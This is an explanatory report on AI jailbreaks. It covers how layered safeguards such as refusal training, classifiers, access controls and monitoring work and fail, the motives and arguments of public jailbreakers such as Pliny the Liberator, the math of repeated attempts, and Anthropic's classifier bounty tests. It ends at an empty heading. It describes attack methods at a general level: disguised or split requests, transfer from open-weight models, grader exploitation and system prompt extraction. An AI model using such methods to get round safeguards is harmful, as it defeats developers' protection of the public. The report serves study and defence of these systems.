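# Public jailbreakers and the case for defending AI models against determined attackers

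## Jailbreaks and the safeguards they bypass

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop people from using the model for harm. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a mild example in *Jailbroken*. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, which tools they would need to cut down a stop sign, and it refused to answer. When they wrapped the same question in extra text, GPT-4 answered. Different extra text had the same effect on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Safety training had taught both models to refuse such requests but had not removed their ability to answer them.

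People have shared jailbreaks openly since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. This report uses the term "public jailbreakers" for people outside the developer who make a practice of finding jailbreaks and showing them to everyone. Public jailbreaks hardly matter when the possible harm is minor, but they matter more once a model can help with a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. In June 2026, reports of one jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on a commercial model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank CNAS.

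A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or a few. Definitions of "universal" vary, so headlines about universal jailbreaks can describe quite different findings. CNAS uses the term for text that works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, uses a looser test, counting a technique as universal if it consistently works on most of the target questions within a single field, such as chemical and biological weapons.

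### The layers a request passes through

People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls, so the developer can put checks around the model as well as inside it. By 2026 the leading developers were stacking several such checks, an approach security engineers call defence in depth, on the theory that an attacker who beats one will run into the next.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It works well on requests that resemble the training examples. Wei and colleagues trace its failures to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other until refusing becomes the less likely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learns language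 from a much wider range of text than it learns refusal from, so it can understand some kinds of request that nobody taught it to refuse.

Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. But an attacker can keep trying. If each of twenty attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but OpenAI's harder tests also account for repeated attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

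Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. An input classifier checks the request before the model receives it, so it misses requests whose parts look innocent until the model puts them together. An output classifier checks only the answer, so it misses answers whose disguised meaning is clear only when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks of both kinds against Anthropic's earlier system and replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the question while the model is still writing.

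Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues first run a lightweight classifier that passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. The first classifier can flag generously because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. Both companies have also built classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word. The simplest version converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the numbers.

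Attacks that bypass classifiers often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

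A classifier can't determine from the text alone who is asking. This matters because breaking into a company's network is a crime unless the company has hired you to do it. Access controls therefore reserve the most dangerous abilities for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. With OpenAI's vetted-access setting, Astra's completion rate on requests to write code demonstrating a security flaw rises from 2.4% to 92%. These controls can fail when accounts are stolen or approved users go beyond the work they described, and OpenAI lists both among the threats it plans for.

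Monitoring after the fact looks for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Somebody can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over many sessions, and only a review of the whole record will show this. By then, the person already has the answers. Account bans follow from monitoring, so they come just as late. They stop a person who keeps returning through the same account, but they do much less against somebody who divides the work among several. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because it can also catch people doing legitimate defensive work.

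These slower layers still help when an attack takes many steps. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer that gets past one layer, since it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help to succeed. This reasoning applies less well to cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledges that a single output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can be serious enough to require a response by itself.

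Adding layers of safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail on different requests. Two checks that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI therefore trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers.

### Why the boundary has gaps

Developers train a system on many examples of allowed and forbidden requests, and it learns a boundary between the two rather than following a written rule. For requests the examples don't cover, the boundary is a guess. Better data improves the guess, but as CNAS points out, no model generalises perfectly, and people can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways. Ordinary users rarely make requests that the examples cover badly, but attackers search for them, so a low error rate on everyday traffic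 is weak evidence of how a safeguard will hold up under attack.

Two mathematical results make the point more general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a filter has to use less computation than the model it protects; otherwise one could use the filter as the model. It then uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. If a sealed request takes more computation to open than the filter can do, but no more than the model can, it will pass the filter and reach the model. The paper proves that, if such puzzles exist, there are some models for which no substantially faster prompt filter can tell these requests from innocent ones.

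The proof uses a contrived model, as its authors concede, but the weakness it describes is real. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a later experiment in which researchers used a much simpler disguise to get forbidden requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The theorem applies to filters that sit outside the model and have no access to its internal workings, which excludes classifiers that read activations. The result is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a prompt filter alone than against the layered systems of 2026.

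In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable, to prove that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. Adding a guardrail for each newly found prompt leaves the set finite, so some other prompt will still work. The proof does not show how to find that prompt or how long the search will take. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, concludes that developers should keep searching for weaknesses, update their guardrails continuously and plan for quick recovery, so that finding a new jailbreak requires more resources than attackers have.

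Developers can narrow the gaps by blocking more requests, but this also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin can be wide. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters on Claude Fable 5, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

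The non-profit SecureBio measured this trade-off for OpenAI. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. For any given classifier, catching more attacks means blocking more people who meant no harm, but better engineering can ease the trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues made their classifiers harder to beat while cutting the share of real traffic they would refuse from 0.38% to 0.05%.

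### Three claims that news reports mix up

The word "jailbroken" in a headline may refer to any of three events. In the first, someone gets a model to produce text it was trained to refuse. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card measure this with the production classifiers switched off, and OpenAI notes that the tests cover only one layer of safeguards. In the second, someone also gets past a separate classifier, which is harder because the same prompt has to get an answer from the model without triggering the classifier. In the third, the model gives a startling answer on a subject that no classifier covers, so the classifiers have not failed.

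The third event is the extraction of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Having these instructions does not make the model answer anything it refused before. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to prevent Claude from revealing them. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes discovering system information as something a jailbreak can be used for, and so distinguishes it from the jailbreak itself.

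One story can involve all three. When the public jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported screenshots of answers on sensitive topics and an alleged copy of the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, by which it meant the core safeguards. Both claims could be true, because the two sides could have meant different events.

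### From "Do Anything Now" to guarded models

The first widely shared jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which spread on Reddit and Discord soon after ChatGPT's launch and were named after the character they assigned to the model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and traced them to 803 user accounts. Most of these accounts posted once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days. The best of the three add-on filters that the researchers tried lowered the success rate by only nine percentage points. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 70% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time, but light rewording made the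 strongest ones effective again.

Defences changed in January 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, described a model guarded by classifiers trained to screen both its inputs and its outputs. An attacker now had to beat several systems at once, and the prompts hobbyists had shared in 2023 were no longer enough. A year later, 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's improved version produced no universal jailbreak. That advantage ended in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an automated way of searching for jailbreaks from outside a closed model. CNAS credits it with starting an era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. Developers still went on to release models with far greater hacking ability, relying on the safeguards around them to prevent its misuse.

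They did so without promising that the layers would hold. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI calls them "an endemic issue for AI models". Whether a developer should assume that skilled, persistent people will attack every release remains in dispute. A developer that expects mostly casual misuse can judge its safeguards by how they perform on ordinary traffic, and can keep false positives low. One that prepares for people who will spend a hundred hours on a single model has to pay for attacks on its own system before release, turn away more legitimate users, and sometimes hold a model back.

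## Public jailbreakers and their argument

Much of the case for expecting determined attackers comes from people who attack models and publish the results. The best known is a jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. The programme notes for TWiT's podcast episode *AI Cricket Sorting* (December 2025) introduced Pliny as "the world's most prolific AI red teamer". Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, though people often use the term for jailbreaking that no developer has asked for.

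### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny announces jailbreaks on X, sometimes within hours of a model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. Pliny had posted a prompt that anybody could paste into ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), the prompt got the model to write explicit lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray, until OpenAI patched it. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator known as John V, one of the hosts recalled that a newer model, GPT-5.1, was jailbroken after about a day.

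Pliny also publishes the prompts in a collection called Libertas, Latin for liberty, and believes that developers train their models against it. Pliny's work includes extracting system prompts as well. Early members of Pliny's online community challenged each other to leak the instructions behind custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users can build. Pliny's stated reason for this work is freedom of information. Pliny argues that people will do more and more of their thinking with AI models, so limits on what the models may say will end up limiting the people.

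The community, a Discord server called BASI, began in May 2023 with Pliny and a few friends from Twitter. By December 2025 it had about 40,000 members, by John V's count. Members trade techniques, hold competitions and teach beginners. Companies may sponsor events only if all the resulting data becomes public. John V also says several AI security start-ups copy material from the server to build their defences.

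Pliny and John V lead BT6, a much smaller group of 28 hackers. It tests whole systems, including the email accounts, browsers and other tools that companies connect to a model. Its members press clients to publish the findings, but John V told Latent Space that the group is "open source up until we can't be". Some clients refuse, and he admits that BT6 then sometimes accepts secrecy in exchange for early access to new technology.

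Pliny gives several reasons for jailbreaking, and some of them conflict. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that public red teaming is a public service because it does part of the developers' job and gives the best chance of finding harmful flaws in time to patch them. In the same interview, Pliny gave a more personal motive: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Pliny described each new jailbreak as a victory over a company with far more money and researchers. Pliny also hoped to convince people that guardrails are mostly fruitless and that it would be better to remove a model's "chains", partly to lower the odds of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI. Patching the flaws Pliny finds serves the first aim but works against the last, because it strengthens the guardrails.

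By the end of 2025 Pliny was more specific about what to do instead. Pliny told Latent Space that connecting guardrails with safety is a waste of time, because an experienced attacker who meets a refusal will switch to another model, while each added layer makes the guarded model less capable and creative. Pliny wants safety work to concentrate on harm in the physical world and on the software around the model. If an AI agent could leak somebody's credit card number, for instance, BT6 recommends fixing the flaw in the surrounding system before retraining the model. The group tries to avoid contracts that would change a model's personality or make it refuse more.

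### Why people jailbreak

Pliny has made a public career of jailbreaking and may not be typical. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest picture of early jailbreakers. It draws on interviews with 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about breaking language models, then asked each interviewee to suggest others, and stopped when new interviews added little. Their sample included security testers, professors, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, and four agreed to take part.

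Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what participants say instead of testing one chosen in advance. They labelled passages in almost 27 hours of recordings and sorted the labels into categories. Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see how quickly the models give way to "a clever opponent". Others hoped to be hired or liked the attention a good post brought, and a few already did the work for a living.

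None of the 28 participants expressed an interest in doing harm. This is weak evidence about malicious jailbreakers, because the researchers recruited people who shared their work openly and included the absence of malice in their definition of the activity. They described the range of motives among public jailbreakers but chose not to estimate how common each one is.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, measured how many ordinary users had tried to get around a chatbot's refusal. They screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. They avoided the word "jailbreak", which many people might not apply to themselves. About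 28% of those who answered had tried, half of them more than once. Among people who had met a refusal, about two thirds had tried.

Of the 906 participants, 121 had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 129 to explore its abilities and limits, and 120 to get specific information. Some gave more than one reason. One participant had been writing a novel with a chatbot that would not describe a gory scene.

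This definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include a person who rewords a question once after a clumsy refusal, and the survey did not ask what the request was or whether the attempt worked. Still, if the sample is representative, roughly one UK adult in ten had tried jailbreaking in this sense by mid-2024. Pushing against a refusal is therefore normal behaviour, which makes it hard for developers to identify a person with a bad purpose by persistence alone.

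### The argument, step by step

Public jailbreakers seldom set out their case formally. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Trying to jailbreak a model costs very little.
2. Many people try, and they change their approach when it fails.
3. They share what works, and a method that works on one model often works on others.
4. What a hobbyist can find, a malicious person can find too.
5. So a safeguard that only friendly users have tested is untested.

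Attacking a chatbot takes little effort because anyone who can write a sentence can try it, whereas breaking into a phone takes specialist knowledge. Apart from the professionals, most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attack. More ambitious jailbreaks take longer, though not always much longer. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a universal jailbreak that took two to three hours to get working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm on three of the four frontier models of the time. However, attackers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's improved classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, so the premise that jailbreaking takes little effort is weaker for the best-guarded subjects than for the rest.

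The claim that attackers are numerous and adapt is easier to support. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which just over 400 people made more than 250,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once. The attacks resembled jailbreaks, but contestants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Prize money also attracts attackers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak models from the leading companies.

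Adaptation matters because developers often test with a fixed list of attacks. A speaker who helps run the Gray Swan contests argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such lists give a "false sense of security", since a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against the next variation. The speaker has an obvious interest in promoting contests, but CAISI reaches the same conclusion. Attackers can also be AI models. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and it succeeded more often than human red teamers did.

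Public jailbreakers themselves demonstrate the part of the argument about sharing, and even professionals depend on shared methods. One member of a company's red team told Inie and colleagues that the team had begun with a framework from academic research, then started over and done what Twitter users were already doing. It is less clear how well a shared method will work on other models. Gray Swan, the company behind the contests, found that attacks designed for one model often worked on others. CAISI found that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true.

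That pattern should reassure developers with strong safeguards, since tricks for weak models would mostly fail on theirs, but it has exceptions. In September 2026, a guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers had found on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that then worked directly on frontier systems. Even if most such attacks don't transfer, an attacker who can run the weak model at home can generate large numbers of them and needs only one to work on the stronger model. Developers can't see this preparation, so they can't interrupt it with monitoring or account bans.

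The weakest step in the argument is the inference from hobbyists' abilities to criminals'. Some public jailbreakers spend hours a day with these models, and most people who want to do harm have neither the practice nor the patience. A skilled hobbyist's success shows that an equally skilled malicious person could succeed too, but there may be very few such people. Somebody who copies a published prompt that works doesn't need that skill, though, so public jailbreakers themselves make the premise partly true. Well-funded attackers can also hire people as good as any hobbyist. John V points to a post in which Pliny warned that attackers could divide a malicious job among several AI agents, and says they did so eleven months later. That makes Pliny a good forecaster, but it doesn't show whether the attackers had read the post.

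The conclusion overreaches slightly as worded. Friendly users can show how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests and how often a model volunteers something dangerous without any pushing, but they can't show how well the safeguard holds up against somebody who studies it and tries again after every failure. A safeguard that only friendly users have tried can fairly be called "untested against attack", which is enough to support the argument's practical point that developers should have skilled people attack a safeguard before relying on it.

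### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 78 models, gives current values of *p*. One of its benchmarks measures how often a jailbreak gets help with chemical weapons in a single attempt. In November 2026 the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for its sister model Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With these values, the formula gives the following chances of at least one success.

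| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Someone attacking Gemini 4 Neon would have a better than even chance of at least one success within 12 attempts, and someone attacking Astra within 50. Fifty attempts might take a patient person an evening. Halving the single-attempt success rate, *p*, roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. To keep the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts to 5%, a developer would have to reduce *p* to about 1 in 20,000, some 270 times lower than Astra's.

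Gray Swan takes the attacks for its tests from its public competitions, so practised people wrote them. A beginner would probably do worse, and an expert who tailored an attack to one model could do better. Each success in these figures is also only one harmful answer, which is far less than someone would need to build a weapon. If an attacker had to find a new narrow jailbreak for every question, the first answer from Astra would take about 70 attempts on average, and ten answers would take about 700. An attacker with a universal jailbreak needs to find it only once and can keep using it until the developer notices.

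The larger problem is that real attempts aren't independent. Attackers differ in skill, models differ in strength, and ten rewordings of a bad idea may all fail for the same reason. This variation lowers the chance that any one attacker succeeds at least once. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 14% of attempts and the other nine never do, the average rate is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts each, only about 10% of attackers will have succeeded at least once, compared with the 51% that the formula gives.

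Contest results suggest that breaks are more concentrated among some attackers than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. At that rate, if attempts were independent, anyone who sent 50 messages would have had a 76% chance of at least one break. The average entrant sent over 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others no doubt sent a few messages and left, and the published totals don't show how many failed for lack of effort and how many for lack of skill. The share of messages that produced a break also varied by model, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

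A developer needs to know how likely it is that anyone will find a jailbreak and share it, and variation between attackers does little to lower that probability once there are many of them. In the imaginary example, most attackers fail, but a group of 50 would almost certainly (99.5%) include at least one skilled attacker. If that person posts the method, the others can use it without any skill of their own.

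Repeated attempts become more likely to succeed as the attacker sees each refusal, works out what may have caused it and adjusts. If the chance of success against Astra began at 1.4% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 86% instead of 51%. The rate of improvement is invented, but any improvement would raise the overall chance.

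Bans and monitoring lower the chance of success by limiting how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose that the developer closes the account after one in twenty failed attempts, on average. The chance of success within 50 attempts then falls from 51% to about 21%, because most attackers lose access before they succeed. But an attacker who opens a new account after each ban has about a 71% chance over five accounts, each used until the developer closes it. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that providers had issued warnings but never a ban, so at that time bans may have done little to stop even the most visible attacker in the field.

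Attackers can also move between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which people refused by one model will probably try several others until they find a weak one, give up, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. No developer can see the whole series of attempts, so each one's monitoring starts without any record of the earlier ones. The formula's exact output shouldn't be taken as a forecast for any real attacker, but even after all these corrections, a failure rate that sounds tiny for one request can be large for a determined person and larger still for a community.

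### What the public record leaves out

Public jailbreakers post their successes and rarely their failures. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised record of their prompts or the answers, so they could not have calculated a failure rate. In the November contest, where messages were counted, 97% failed. Anyone who knew the field only from posts on X would have seen the 3% that succeeded. A screenshot can prove that a safeguard is breakable, which Anthropic and OpenAI already concede. Measuring how much effort it takes to break one also requires a record of the hours spent and the failed attempts.

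Much of what gets posted is also harmless. GPT-4o's rude lyrics endangered no one, and when VentureBeat asked about shared images of Taylor Swift, the examples from Pliny's server showed her having a drink. Early jailbreakers played games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Other posted answers look dangerous but may be wrong, and most readers can't check a recipe for a nerve agent. Tests on Claude Opus 4 showed that a prompt that gets past the classifiers can also make the model much worse at science.

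One of the 28 interviewees had a reply to this. He said he didn't care whether an AI said racist things, but he did care whether a company that tried to stop its AI from doing something could do so. On this view, even a silly jailbreak is evidence about a company's control over its AI. That was a reasonable inference in 2022, when models relied almost entirely on refusal training, which covered rude jokes and weapons alike. It is much weaker for models with separate classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, because a prompt for explicit lyrics may never have had to get past those classifiers.

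0dev's *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises a complaint from a self-described security professional that Pliny relies on old, basic techniques and that the drama around them encourages heavy-handed rules for open models. An anonymous post is poor evidence about Pliny's skill, and if such techniques still work on new models, that reflects worse on the developers than on Pliny.

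A more serious gap is that expecting attackers does not by itself justify publishing working attacks. Even if all five steps are true, a developer could meet the demand in private by hiring red teams, running prize contests or paying outsiders for reports. Gray Swan has paid contestants more than $1 million since September 2024. Justifying the publication of a working prompt requires a further claim, such as that developers ignore private reports, that attackers would soon have found the method anyway, or that defenders gain more from seeing it than attackers do.

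There is some evidence for the last of these. Company red teams learned from Twitter, and security start-ups study Pliny's server. But Pliny, who defends public jailbreaking as a way to get flaws fixed, also told VentureBeat that no developer had ever fully patched one of the jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would make an old prompt work again. If that is right, publishing a jailbreak gives everyone a working method without producing a lasting fix. It may still show the public how fragile safeguards are, but a demonstration that left out the prompt would show much the same thing.

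Pliny answers that developers and contest organisers keep the community's discoveries to themselves, when the people who did the work should at least be able to see the results and build on them. Pliny therefore demanded open data before taking further part in an Anthropic jailbreaking challenge. This position is less absolute than BT6's talk of "radical transparency" suggests, since Pliny told Latent Space that the data could come out after a delay and that some of it could be kept from a direct enemy. Early jailbreakers met little disapproval. Only one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned a complaint, from somebody who wished the interviewee had not publicised the jailbreaks.

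### Stronger safeguards or fewer

People can accept the whole argument and still want opposite things from developers. Some jailbreakers break safeguards because they want better ones, or want companies to hold back until they have them. The interviewee who spoke of clever opponents was worried that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would keep building more powerful systems, believing he could control them. Another told Inie and colleagues that there were applications people should not build as long as nobody could fix a certain kind of attack.

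Pliny and John V conclude from the same failures that developers should stop restricting what models say. John V compares current safeguards to bubble wrap and would rather see research into how models work internally. Pliny thinks most users would prefer a freer model. The survey's support for that claim is mixed. Of the regular users who answered, 58% said a chatbot had never refused them anything, but most of those who had met a refusal pushed back.

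A developer weighing a jailbreaker's advice on what to do next has to know which kind of jailbreaker is giving it. Both kinds can report the same flaw accurately, and a bug report is useful whatever its author's politics. But the advice to drop safeguards depends on the claim that safeguards are futile, which the five steps don't include.

The evidence is against that claim in its general form. If guardrails made no difference, all models would break at about the same rate, but in the November contest the easiest model broke about 38 times as often as the hardest. Pliny conceded in 2024 that models with strict content filters were among the hardest to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that his team has jailbroken every model it tested, but that models have become harder to break. He attributes the improvement mainly to developers' effort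 and investment. He hasn't seen smarter models do much to recognise and resist harmful requests by themselves, as people had once hoped. A developer that stops investing in safeguards therefore can't expect the next model's intelligence to make up for it.

The other half of Pliny's case, that attackers will switch models, is harder to dismiss. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents. If an open model can give the same help, a strong safeguard on a closed model mostly sends attackers elsewhere, while legitimate users still put up with its false positives. But only the most advanced models can help with some tasks, including some kinds of hacking. Attackers then have no alternative, so every extra hour a safeguard adds to their work is worthwhile.

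## Anthropic's open tests of its classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 Anthropic has repeatedly invited outsiders to attack its classifiers. It has published how many attempts people made and roughly how long they spent, figures that posts on X usually lack. Attackers won some of these contests and lost others.

### The prototype test

The first large test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic ran it over two months with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Those invited included university professors, paid testers of language models and keen newcomers. Anthropic counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks.

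Anthropic estimated participants' working time from usage logs, which it calibrated against self-reported hours from a survey. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a best estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the company's announcements is the cautious, low end of that range.

Participants tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the safeguards fitted together. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten and could earn $15,000, while partial successes earned less. For grading, Anthropic first asked the questions of a model trained without refusals and listed the key facts in its replies. An AI grader then checked how many of those facts each participant had obtained. An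 answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer. Most participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Under that standard, the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

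One report seemed to contain answers to every question. Anthropic did not count it as a universal jailbreak because it traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. That is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

Many of the strongest reports exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which scored points because of their length. Anthropic thinks these answers were often much less useful than their scores suggest.

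Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In the partial results given in the paper, more than 30 reports got past the safeguards on the easiest question and four on the hardest.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. The paper illustrates this by treating the best participant's score of six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process. At that rate, someone would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process only about 0.6% of the time. This calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores the possibility that a person who fails at one step will try again.

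The prototype's more serious limitation was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. The test showed that a classifier could resist skilled attackers for thousands of hours, but left open whether one with few enough refusals to be usable could do the same.

### How the classifiers are made

Anthropic begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or producing them on a larger scale.

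A model trained without refusals then writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also gives a model descriptions of known techniques and has it invent new attacks. Contractors supply harmless requests so that the classifier learns what to let through. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

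From this material Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. It cannot restart an answer it has stopped, so one mistaken high estimate is enough to spoil a harmless reply. The training takes account of this. If *s* is the current estimate and *m* is the highest so far, the training judges the classifier on

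(1 − *ω*)*s* + *ωm*

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the highest estimate from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer.

Anthropic built an improved version on a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted subjects and recalibrated thresholds. It tested this version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Without classifiers, 86% of them worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic reports that the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, although it was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

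Anthropic also tried a sample of prompts from the human test on models with different safeguards. About 16% worked on a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had altered many of the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Refusal training reduced the figure to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these prompts. But the prompts in both experiments were fixed, and a human attacker would revise them after a refusal.

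### The public challenge of February 2025

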